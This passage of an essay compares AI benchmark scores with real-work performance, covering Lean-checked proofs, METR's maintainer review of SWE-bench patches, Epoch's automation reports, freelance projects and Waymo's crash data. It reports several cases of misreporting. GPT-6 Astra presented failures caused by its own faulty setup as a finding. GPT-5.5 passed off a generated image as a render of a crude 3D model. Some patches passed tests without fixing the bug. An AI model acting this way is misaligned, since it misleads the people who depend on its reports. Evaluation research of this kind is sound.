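It does provide good evidence that people and models make different mistakes. About 73% of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. People were most accurate on questions about pictures and least accurate on mathematics and reasoning, and models showed the reverse order. Extra thinking raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic questions but by only 3 on visual ones. These results fit METR's finding that agents have much shorter time horizons when they have to read a screen.

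### How a proof checker turns errors into progress

A model that miscounts the mugs usually gets no sign of its error, whereas one that writes a faulty proof in Lean can get one at once. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains that Lean's main attraction is Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already checked. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how a small program at the centre of Lean, called the kernel, has to accept every proof.

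An agent using Lean breaks a theorem into smaller claims and writes a proof of one of them. If Lean rejects the proof, it reports where the problem is, and the agent can fix that part or try another route. A failed attempt wastes only time and computing power. Once Lean accepts the proof, the agent can rely on the claim for the rest of the work.

Checking each step matters most in long arguments. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. Without a checker, the chance that the whole proof is right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. With a checker that catches each mistake immediately, the model needs about 1,010 attempts on average to get through all 1,000 steps.

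The calculation assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success. But if a model always fails at one step, as Astra does on some of the exam's questions, the checker will keep rejecting its work until the model learns something from the error messages or finds a way around that step.

### Riemann, 722 manuscripts and old video games

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread out. He had found the proof with Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean and no ordinary paper. Reading the lines at one per second would take a person about 590 eight-hour days.

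Checking them took about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code and that two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the one already stated in Mathlib. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of them took less than 28 minutes.

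Claude also had human help. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

OpenAI's release the month before involved much less steering. It consisted of 722 manuscripts, which TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) describes as 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems. The model therefore made progress on roughly 9% of the problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classes 63% of the 372 as full solutions, or about 6% of all the problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a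 single prompt to a single agent. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

Results are easier to interpret when the number of attempts is known. When OpenAI announced ten earlier results, Willison (2026) noted that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without success. Such announcements select for success, so they can mislead in the opposite direction from Humanity's First Exam.

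Reconstructing the source code of old video games is another task where checking is easy. Hobbyists have long tried to do this from the finished programs, which used to take teams of volunteers years. 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that by October 2026 they were doing it with AI. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) says the work suits AI agents because they can automatically compare their results with the original. An agent can keep changing its code until the two match. The original game also contains everything the agent has to reproduce, so the agent never has to guess what a client wants.

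### Does the checker explain the success?

AI may succeed in these cases because a computer can check the answer, but the tasks are also stable, the agent can undo any step, and nobody is trying to exploit its mistakes. A list of successes cannot show which of these features was responsible, and the same problem applies to Gigerenzer's stable-world principle.

A verifier can help during training, while a model searches for an answer, and in confirming the result afterwards. The evidence differs for each stage.

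Confirmation is the best supported. Without machine checking, nobody could have trusted 17 million lines of unexplained proof within a day. People had to check OpenAI's attempts at a set of ten research problems. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company initially thought its answer to the second problem was probably correct, but withdrew that view after experts and others examined the answer.

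However, Lean can only confirm the statement that somebody has written down. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it doesn't exclude zero, which Lean counts as a natural number. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main result. The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case because experts had already put the correct statement in Mathlib. Mathlib, which people spent years building, is also environmental support.

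Only about 45% of the October papers came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. This is weak evidence that Lean kept errors out of the papers that used it, because even if errors were unrelated to Lean, all three withdrawn papers would lack Lean code about one time in six.

The October papers are better evidence about the search. OpenAI said it would add more Lean proofs as it obtained them, so the model must have found at least some of its arguments without a complete Lean proof. The single prompt means that nobody guided the model along the way, but it doesn't rule out help from a checker, which an agent can run hundreds of times while answering one prompt.

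A cleaner example comes from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Scientific American reports that an experimental OpenAI system solved five of the six problems without tools or internet access, so no outside checker could have helped it during the search. Three former medallists graded its proofs. But olympiad problems have fairly short solutions that somebody already knows, so this result does not show that a model could work without a checker on a proof as long as Alpöge's.

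Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, who are experts in Lean, say in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems "both formally and informally". A checker during the search therefore seems useful but often unnecessary. A direct test would give the same model the same open problems and token budget, with Lean available in only half of the runs.

A verifier's influence is hardest to remove when it comes through training. *OpenAI Solves (Some) Formal Math Olympiad Problems*, a forum post from 2022, quotes OpenAI's description of an early system that wrote proofs in Lean. OpenAI trained the system on each new proof that Lean accepted, and it went on to solve harder problems. More generally, METR points out that developers can train on any automatically graded task. The olympiad system that had no checker during the contest may well have learned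 from one beforehand.

If so, the checker's contribution has become part of the model and remains when the model is used for other jobs. An employer whose work has no verifier would lose help with finding and confirming answers but would keep whatever the model had learned. How useful that is depends on whether skills from checkable tasks carry over to others, and the evidence on this is thin. Checkable answers are certainly not enough to make models good at a task. Counting mugs in a picture has one right answer, and developers can easily generate pictures with a known number of mugs, yet counting is still among the models' weaker skills.

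Williams raises the possibility that AI will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Wedding planning has no equivalent of a proof checker, but it also involves guests who change their minds, nonrefundable deposits and a couple who may not know what they want until they see it. If an agent planned a wedding badly, the missing checker would be only one of several possible causes.

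## Benchmark scores compared with performance at real work

Most work has nothing like a proof checker, so somebody has to judge whether the result is good enough to use. Researchers have compared such judgements with benchmark scores in three ways. Some show the same AI output to an automatic grader and to the people who would use it. Others give models real jobs and mark the results as they would an employee's. Others run trials in which people do a task with an AI's help.

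### The same code judged by tests and by maintainers

Grading the same work in two ways isolates the effect of the grading method. METR did this in March 2026 with SWE-bench Verified, the set of Python problems. The benchmark counts a patch (a proposed change to the code) as correct if it passes certain tests. In real projects, maintainers also read each patch and decide whether to merge it (add it to the project). METR paid four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects to review patches as they would in real life. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, and 265 of these patches had passed the tests.

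The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and that the projects really had merged years earlier. METR did not tell them which patches came from people. They would have merged only 68% of the human ones. METR treated the other rejections as noise in the maintainers' decisions and corrected for it by dividing every model's acceptance rate by the human one:

$$\text{adjusted acceptance} = \frac{\text{raw acceptance}}{0.68}$$

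A model whose patches the maintainers would merge for 34% of the problems therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%, and people get 100%.

On average, adjusted acceptance was 24.2 percentage points below the test score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The adjustment divides raw acceptance by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. That increase was 34.9 − 24.2 = 10.7 points, so raw acceptance, the share of the agents' patches that maintainers would have merged, was about 23%. Allowing for noise raises it to about 33%, compared with an average test score of about 58%.

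METR says that roughly half of the test-passing patches are unfit to merge, even after the adjustment, but the averages are closer to four in ten.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate for human patches could easily be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap anywhere from about 16 to 30 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers err only by rejecting good patches. If they sometimes accept bad ones too, the adjusted model scores are too high. But maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which had been part of the projects for years, and that would make the adjusted scores too low.

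The maintainers' strictness about final details does not seem to explain the result. They also estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and they put about 85% of the human patches at least 80% of the way there. When METR counted every patch that reached 80% as a success, the models still scored only about half as high as they had on the tests.

Maintainers could reject a patch because it did not fix the problem, broke other code, or was poorly written, for example because it was long-winded or didn't match the project's style. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly fixing the problem. On many problems where its predecessor had failed the tests, Claude Opus 4 fell short only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5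 wrote considerably worse code than the Anthropic models. A patch that passes the tests but leaves the bug in place is a failure by the benchmark's own standard, though some complaints about style may be a matter of taste.

METR helped the models by asking the maintainers to overlook a lack of new tests and by deleting debugging files that agents had left behind. But the agents got only one attempt, while a human developer can usually read a reviewer's comments and try again. METR therefore does not claim that the models were unable to write acceptable patches, and it thinks better prompts and elicitation would probably solve many of the remaining problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the models of late 2026 would do.

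A smaller METR comparison in 2025 gave a starker result. METR staff reviewed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's work on 18 larger tasks. The human solutions to these tasks averaged more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. The model passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of its passing solutions was ready to merge. METR estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes to finish each passing solution, about a third of the time for the whole task. Larger changes may leave more room for faults that tests miss, but about seven passing solutions are too few to establish this, and the two studies also used different reviewers and projects.

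### Graders that are too strict

Tests can also reject good work. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one problem. OpenAI found this kind of error far more common in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests require details the instructions don't mention, and some instructions omit a requirement or point the model towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests check too little and let incomplete work pass. The engineers who reviewed the tasks chose this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while an automated review with a final human check put the figure at 4.1%.

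The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The engineers judged 249 tasks, or 34.1%, to be broken. If they were right, solving every sound task would earn a model only 65.9 points, so a score of 80.3% must include at least 14 points from broken tasks. Lax tests could account for some of these points. A model might earn others by guessing an unstated requirement or remembering the original code from training, neither of which is quite what the benchmark is supposed to measure. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified.

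These benchmarks would not be representative of a programmer's job even with a perfect grader. Brand and Denain (2025) found in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that about 90% of the problems were expected to take an experienced engineer an hour or less to fix. Nearly half the problems came from one project, the web framework Django, and half dated from 2020 or earlier. All the projects are public and popular, so models have probably seen this code in training. Models would not have that advantage with a company's private code.

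Brand and Denain still thought that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized problems in Python projects. METR's result qualifies this, because the maintainers in its study were judging such fixes. The 24-point gap measures only the difference between two graders on familiar code and clearly described problems, so it doesn't include any drop in an agent's performance on unfamiliar code or vague requests.

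### Epoch's staff try to automate their own jobs

One way to include those losses is to give models tasks from a real workplace and mark the results by that workplace's standards. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, has done this with its own work. Its researcher Anson Ho began by testing models on tasks from his job, and they failed all of them. His essay, *How close is AI to taking my job?*, explains why he did not simply rely on GDPval, a benchmark of realistic tasks from jobs across the American economy that OpenAI built with the help of hundreds of experts. Models were beating people on GDPval soon after its release, while Ho still had plenty to do, so it was not the ideal early sign of automation it had seemed to be.

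Epoch extended his experiment into the Epoch Automation Reports. In the October edition, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee. It got one attempt at each task and no human help.

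In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch's staff graded the results by hand against lists of requirements. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have sent back every one of these pieces of work if an employee had handed it in.

A model that meets 65% of the requirements may be less than 65% of the way to doing the job, because the requirements it meets may be the easy ones and an employer needs every requirement met at once. If a task had ten requirements and a model met each one independently with a probability of 65%, it would produce finished work only about 1% of the time. At 82%, it would do so about 14% of the time, and it would need about 93% to succeed half of the time. Real requirements are neither equally hard nor independent, but the example shows how a score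 could rise steadily for a long time while the model finishes little work, and how the amount of finished work could then increase quickly.

The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models instead of a mistake in its own setup. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a crowded chart that was hard to read, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a simple one.

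Epoch has also automated part of the basic charting in its daily work. Hong and colleagues dropped this task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Dropping it makes sense for a test of what AI can't yet do, but the average then slightly understates how much AI can do. If the charting task had stayed in with a perfect score, an average of 65% over 11 tasks would have become about 68% over 12. The effect would grow if Epoch kept removing tasks as models mastered them.

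*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models in November. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but neither they nor the other four models met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

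Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, but their scores on Epoch's own work differed by 17 points. Part of that difference may be luck, because there were so few tasks. If the difference is real, an employer choosing between the two models would learn more from testing them on a few of its own tasks than from the index.

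Unlike the models, Epoch's employees can ask what an unclear request is for, show a colleague a rough draft and remember what the editor disliked last month. They also gain experience on the job, whereas the models started each task with only the background that Epoch had prepared. The models therefore had to meet a standard that people normally reach with help and revision. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches on a second look, so Epoch's staff might not score 100% on their first drafts either. A fairer comparison would grade drafts by people who had received the same briefing and had nobody to ask.

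### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work, from architecture and product design to video and music. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes it as 240 self-contained projects from the freelance market that took professionals more than 6,000 hours in all, or about 25 each. The projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. A project might require a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, or a one-minute animated advertisement to go with a voice recording.

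Human evaluators compare each AI result with what the paid professional delivered. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. When the index came out, the best agent reached 2.5% (six projects). By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8% (38 projects), Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

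Part of this rise came from better support. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with Scale AI, had moved to the strongest available scaffold for each family of models and added a tool for operating programs on a screen. Each agent had a computer with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a graphics processor when it needed one. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back until it approved the work or the money ran out. The Center found that this review improved the results, but it did not publish scores with and without it. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* had already concluded that the first round of tests probably understated the models' abilities. The sixfold increase is therefore evidence of what agents could do in mid-2026 under good conditions, but it does not isolate how much the models had improved.

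The three models tested in July all had the improved setup, so comparing them with each other is safer. However, Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, while the other two had $50. The Center gave Fable 5 more because it costs more per token, and set the budgets so that few projects would hit the limit.

Human evaluation is expensive, so the Center also tried using an AI judge. The judge opened both versions of a project in the proper applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center set its threshold using four older models, so that the judge's overall acceptance rate matched the human rate of 3.3%, and then tried it on two newer ones:

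| Model | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older models used to set the threshold | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

For GPT-5.5, people accepted 15 projects and the judge accepted 43, so people rejected at least 28 of the projects that the judge accepted. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a redesigned bathroom and produce realistic pictures of the model. It made a crude model, then used an image generator to create an attractive picture that was not based on it. Anyone who opened the 3D file would have seen this. The Center thinks the judge often missed such problems because judging the work, like doing it, requires operating professional software, which is one of the skills that agents are still worst at.

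The judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for telling which of two models is better. But a forecaster using it to estimate how many freelance projects AI could complete would have been wrong by a factor of two or three. It had looked accurate when the Center checked it against the older models. A grader that can spot a weak model's bad work may miss faults in a stronger model's work because they are harder to see.

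The index also complicates the use of time horizons, because the agents' chance of success stayed level or rose slightly as projects took humans longer. The agents could not transcribe a piece of music, which may be quick for a professional, but they finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. An agent's ability to usually complete a four-hour programming task is therefore very weak evidence that it can do a four-hour task in music or design.

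Other tests of professional work give much higher scores. *APEX Benchmarks*, a leaderboard from Mercor, which builds tests with professional experts, includes investment banking, law and consulting tasks that take people several hours. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5% on these tasks. Fable 5.1, a close relative of the model that scored 15.8% on the freelance projects, scores 68.6%. The two tests differ in subject, tools, grading and the standard for success, so the gap of more than 50 points between the related models cannot be attributed to any one of these. The gap does show that estimates of how much professional work AI can do depend heavily on which work is tested and what standard is applied.

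### Developers working with AI

People who use an AI system can make up for its weaknesses or fail to benefit from its strengths. Only a trial that allows AI in some cases and withholds it in others can measure the net effect. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks they needed to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

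The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had saved them 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. METR was surprised, partly because the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems on their own. It later suggested that the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers made the slowdown slightly less surprising.

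A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that a developer always tries the AI first and does the task by hand if the result is unusable. Let *c* be the time spent on instructing the AI, waiting and checking, as a share of the time the task normally takes, and let *p* be the chance that the result is usable. Then

$$\frac{\text{time with AI}}{\text{time without AI}} = c + (1 - p)$$

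If *c* is 0.3 and *p* is 0.5, the developer saves 20% of their time. But if the 50% comes from a benchmark and only half of the passing patches are good enough for the project, *p* is 0.25, and the developer takes 5% longer than without the AI. These figures are invented, and real developers can use part of an answer or give up on the AI early. Still, the formula shows why a model that can solve many problems alone may slow an expert down, since checking all its answers can take more time than the usable ones save.

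The developers' experience also made them hard to help. Maintainers had been far faster than outside contractors on METR's own code, so a tool that worked as fast as a contractor could greatly help a newcomer but slow down someone who already knew where the fault was. The trial is therefore good evidence about how early-2025 tools affected experts on large, familiar projects, but poor evidence about their effect on most other programmers.

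METR repeated the experiment later in 2025 and reported in February 2026 that the result had probably reversed. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though the margins of error for both groups included no effect. By then, many developers did not want to work without AI. Some left out tasks they would have hated to do by hand, which are likely to be the tasks where AI helps most. METR therefore thought its figures were unreliable and probably understated the speedup, and it planned to change the design. Because the result went from a slowdown to a likely speedup in less than a year, the first trial is not a reliable estimate of how useful coding agents are in late 2026.

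### Patients working with AI

Andrew Bean and co-authors at the University of Oxford ran a trial that more directly compared how a system performs alone and with users. They gave 1,298 members of the British public short descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten, and asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

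The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases and chose the right action in about 56% when the researchers gave them the descriptions directly. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 35% of cases and chose the right action in less than 45%, which was no better than the people without chatbots did.

People often left out symptoms that mattered, and the models often mentioned a relevant condition that the person then failed to include in the answer. The 95% also depended a good deal on how the models received the facts. Doctors had written the descriptions, so a model that received one directly had all the important facts in a few sentences, while in the conversations someone first had to work out which facts were important.

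A medical exam question also supplies the relevant facts, so a high exam score mainly shows that a model can use facts once it has them. That is still a real ability. A doctor who types a careful summary of a case would be much closer to the first condition of the trial than to the second, and might get better answers. The three models are also old, and later ones may be better at drawing information out of people. Neither point would make the exam score a good forecast of how well a chatbot helps a worried person who asks it for advice.

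### Which causes are limits of the model

These comparisons suggest four reasons why a system may do worse at real work than on a benchmark: the benchmark's grader is too lenient, the system lacks context, it gets no chance to revise, or people use it badly. A forecaster needs to know which of these are limits of the model, because the others might disappear when an employer changes the setup, even with the same model.

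Replacing a lenient grader with a stricter one gives a better estimate of how well the system was already doing, because the work itself does not change. The faults that the stricter grader finds can have different causes. If a patch does not fix the bug, the model got it wrong, but if the code only breaks the project's conventions, perhaps nobody asked the model to follow them. METR could measure how often missing instructions are the cause by telling agents that a maintainer will review their work and showing them the project's style guide. A sharp rise in acceptance would mean that much of the 24-point gap was due to poor elicitation.

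When an agent fails because it lacked context, whether the failure reflects its capability depends on whether it could have found what it needed. No model can know what a client said over lunch. But Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's charts, and Astra had access to every failed run of its pilot experiment, so neither failed for lack of information. In less obvious cases, a tester can supply the missing fact and rerun the task. If the agent then succeeds, the tester still has to determine whether it could have looked the fact up or asked for it, as a good employee often would have.

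Letting agents revise their patches could make a very large difference. In METR's study, maintainers would have merged about 39% of the agent patches that passed the tests, before any adjustment. If agents could fix half of the rejected patches after one round of comments, the figure would rise to about 70%, slightly above the 68% for human patches. METR did not test this, and half is only a guess. But the human patches had already been through review once, so it would be fairer to compare them with agent patches revised after one round of comments than with agents' first attempts.

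Those comments would take maintainers time to write, so when a human reviewer guides the revision, the agent gets credit for some human work. Without a human reviewer, revision depends on whether the model can find faults in its own work. The models that preferred their own output to better human work could not do this well, which is a limit of the models themselves. A separate critic seems to help, as it did with the freelance projects, but an AI critic that can't operate the software will miss some of the same faults as the agent.

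The causes also interact. A stricter grader lowers an agent's score less if the agent can revise its work, and extra context helps more when the person who has it knows how to pass it on. The developer trial probably involved all four causes, so its 19% slowdown can't sensibly be divided among them.

Human use is the hardest of the four to classify. A chatbot that knows medicine will still give poor advice if people leave out an important symptom, but asking about symptoms is a large part of a doctor's job. Whether the failure belongs to the model therefore depends on whether we expect it to serve as a reference book, which it did well, or as a doctor, which it did badly. The study by Bean and co-authors had three groups with chatbots and one without. A fifth group, talking to a human doctor through the same chat window, would show how much of the drop in performance comes from the chatbot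 and how much from having to describe an illness by text.

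## Robots and driverless cars in prepared surroundings

Companies were adapting surroundings to suit their machines long before language models existed. In robotics, an envelope is the space a robot can reach. *Children of the Fourth Revolution* (Floridi, 2011) uses *enveloping* to mean arranging the world so that a machine of limited ability can succeed in it. A dishwasher has its envelope built in, and carmakers build one around their factory robots.

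Floridi thinks enveloping has spread far beyond factories. In *Enveloping the World*, he counts online documents, sensors, satellites and radio tags among the things that make ordinary surroundings readable by machines. A trading program, for example, can buy and sell in a fraction of a second because much of what it needs is already digital. Floridi also claimed in 2011 that driverless vehicles were getting around more easily because their surroundings suited them better, not because the machines had become intelligent.

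In 2014, the economist David Autor made a related distinction between two ways to handle jobs that are hard to automate because nobody can write down exact rules for them. Engineers can control the environment so that the job needs less flexibility, or make the machine more flexible, mainly by having it learn from examples. Ordinary cars depend heavily on a controlled environment. They need smooth, hard ground, so Americans have covered an area about the size of Ohio with roads, car parks and similar surfaces.

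The two approaches should differ in how much preparation a machine needs when it moves to a new site. If engineers have mostly controlled the environment, each new site will need as much preparation as the last one, but if the machine has become more flexible, it should need less.

### Factories and warehouses

General Motors installed the first industrial robot, Unimate, at a plant in New Jersey in 1961. It lifted hot metal castings out of a machine by replaying a stored series of movements. It could not see, so each casting had to be in the same place as the last. Later factories position parts more precisely, using clamps to hold each one where the robot is programmed to reach and a conveyor to bring the next one on time. They also fence off the robot, because an arm that cannot detect people can kill them. In 1979, a robot at a Ford casting plant in Michigan killed Robert Williams, who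 had climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand.

Robots fit windscreens to new cars on assembly lines, but a human technician usually replaces a windscreen that cracks later. The technician has to remove the broken glass, clean a frame that may be rusty and work on whichever car comes in. Years of success on the line are therefore little evidence that a robot could do the repair. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the assembly line, because the repair is a harder job as well as one done in less controlled conditions.

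Soft parts are hard for robots to handle, even in a factory. Tesla built a machine to lay fibreglass mats on the Model 3's battery packs, but Elon Musk said in 2018 that machines were bad at picking up "fluff", and people took over the job. A clamp can hold a steel panel in an exact position, but a floppy mat changes shape whenever something touches it. Many newer factory robots have cameras and can find rigid parts at odd angles, so the parts don't have to be placed as exactly as they did for Unimate.

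Warehouses became another prepared setting. Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva Systems in 2012 and put Kiva's low, wheeled robots in its warehouses. Each robot drives under a free-standing shelf, lifts it and carries it to a worker, who takes out the item a customer ordered. The robot finds its way by reading coded stickers on the floor with a downward-facing camera. The floor is level, the shelves are uniform, one program directs all the traffic, and people normally stay out of the area.

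The robots never touched the goods, which vary far more than the shelves. In 2014 no robot could pick such varied items at a competitive cost. People also had to maintain the arrangement. When something fell off a shelf, a worker had to enter the robots' area to fetch it, and Amazon later supplied a vest that made nearby robots slow down and keep clear.

Amazon has since widened what its robots do. Its Proteus robots, announced in 2022, move carts among people outside the fenced area. In 2025 the company introduced Vulcan, an arm with a sense of touch, and said it could handle about three-quarters of the types of items in stock, leaving the rest to people. If that figure is right, Vulcan is real progress on a task that had seemed out of reach. But the progress came from new machines with better sensors and learned control, so a forecaster could not have predicted it from the number of shelves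 the Kiva robots moved.

### From the desert to a mock city

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert in 2004. The course was 142 miles long, and the best vehicle got stuck after about seven. The following year, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in just under seven hours.

DARPA had chosen the route, so the vehicles did not have to find their own way across the desert. Two hours before the start, it gave each team a file with closely spaced satellite coordinates, the width of the permitted corridor and the speed limits. Carnegie Mellon University's team had people review the route and adjust the plan during those two hours. The vehicles still had to steer around rocks and ditches by themselves, and they had improved a lot in 18 months.

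DARPA's 2007 contest for driverless vehicles took place on the streets of a closed air base in California. Vehicles had to obey traffic rules, merge, park and give way to other cars, some driven by professionals. Six vehicles finished. DARPA supplied a digital map of the roads, and there were no pedestrians or working traffic lights. The result was good evidence that a car could handle other cars on a mapped road, but much weaker evidence that it could drive across a real city.

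### Choosing the streets, mapping them and helping from afar

Companies that put driverless cars on public roads limited where the cars could go. An *operational design domain* is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which an automated vehicle is meant to drive. Under the industry's standard scale, a Level 4 car needs no human driver inside its domain, while a Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, runs Level 4 taxis.

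An operator defines a domain mostly by choosing the conditions in which its cars will drive. If it excludes heavy snow, the cars stay parked in that weather and no failure appears in the record.

Mapping is a more active kind of preparation. Waymo's staff record the lanes, kerbs, crossings and signals before a service opens. The car finds its position by comparing its sensor readings with this map, which frees computing power for tracking whatever is moving or has changed. In 2014, a Google car that met an unexpected detour or a police officer directing traffic would signal for the person in the driver's seat to take over. Autor compared the car to a train on invisible tracks. That comparison no longer fits Waymo's taxis well, because they have nobody in the driver's seat and must at least stop safely when the map is wrong.

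People still help driverless cars from a distance. In *remote assistance*, a car sends its camera views to a worker when its software is uncertain how to proceed, and the worker answers a question or suggests a path. Waymo says the car keeps driving itself. This is less help than steering the car remotely, but it means that cars complete some trips with human help.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 turned off many traffic lights and showed how this support can fail. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, but that they sometimes requested confirmation from a person first. A small team can support a large fleet only if the cars need help at different times, and so many requests arrived together that cars waited in the road and Waymo suspended the service.

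Cruise, a rival owned mainly by General Motors, relied on similar help. Its chief executive said in 2023 that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. That October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and California suspended the company's driverless permits. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in 2024, so judging driverless cars by Waymo alone leaves out a competitor that failed.

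Waymo opened its driverless service to the public around Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. By November 2026 there were more than half a million a week. Expansion also exposed new faults, including at least 19 cases reported by the Austin school district in which Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses. The company recalled its software in December 2025.

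### Waymo's crashes and the human baseline

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crash rate with that of human drivers in the same areas. These are the figures for crashes in which anyone reported an injury, regardless of fault:

| Area | Waymo's driverless miles (millions) | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo crashes per million miles | Difference |
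|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.95 | 0.56 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 6.71 | 0.67 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 2.49 | 0.86 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.25 | 0.52 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 6.44 | 0.81 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |

Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected at the human rate. They also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag opened and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death.

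The human baseline comes from police reports and mileage records for the counties where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that the comparison covers, which do not include freeways. Waymo weights each part of a county by how much its own cars drive there.

This weighting can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose people have eight crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 3.2. If a taxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, the fair human baseline is 6.2. A fleet with four crashes per million miles would look worse than people if compared with 3.2, but better if compared with 6.2.

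Waymo also corrects for injury crashes that people never report to the police. A federal estimate puts these at 32% of the total, so

$$\text{human benchmark} = \frac{\text{police-reported rate}}{1 - 0.32}$$

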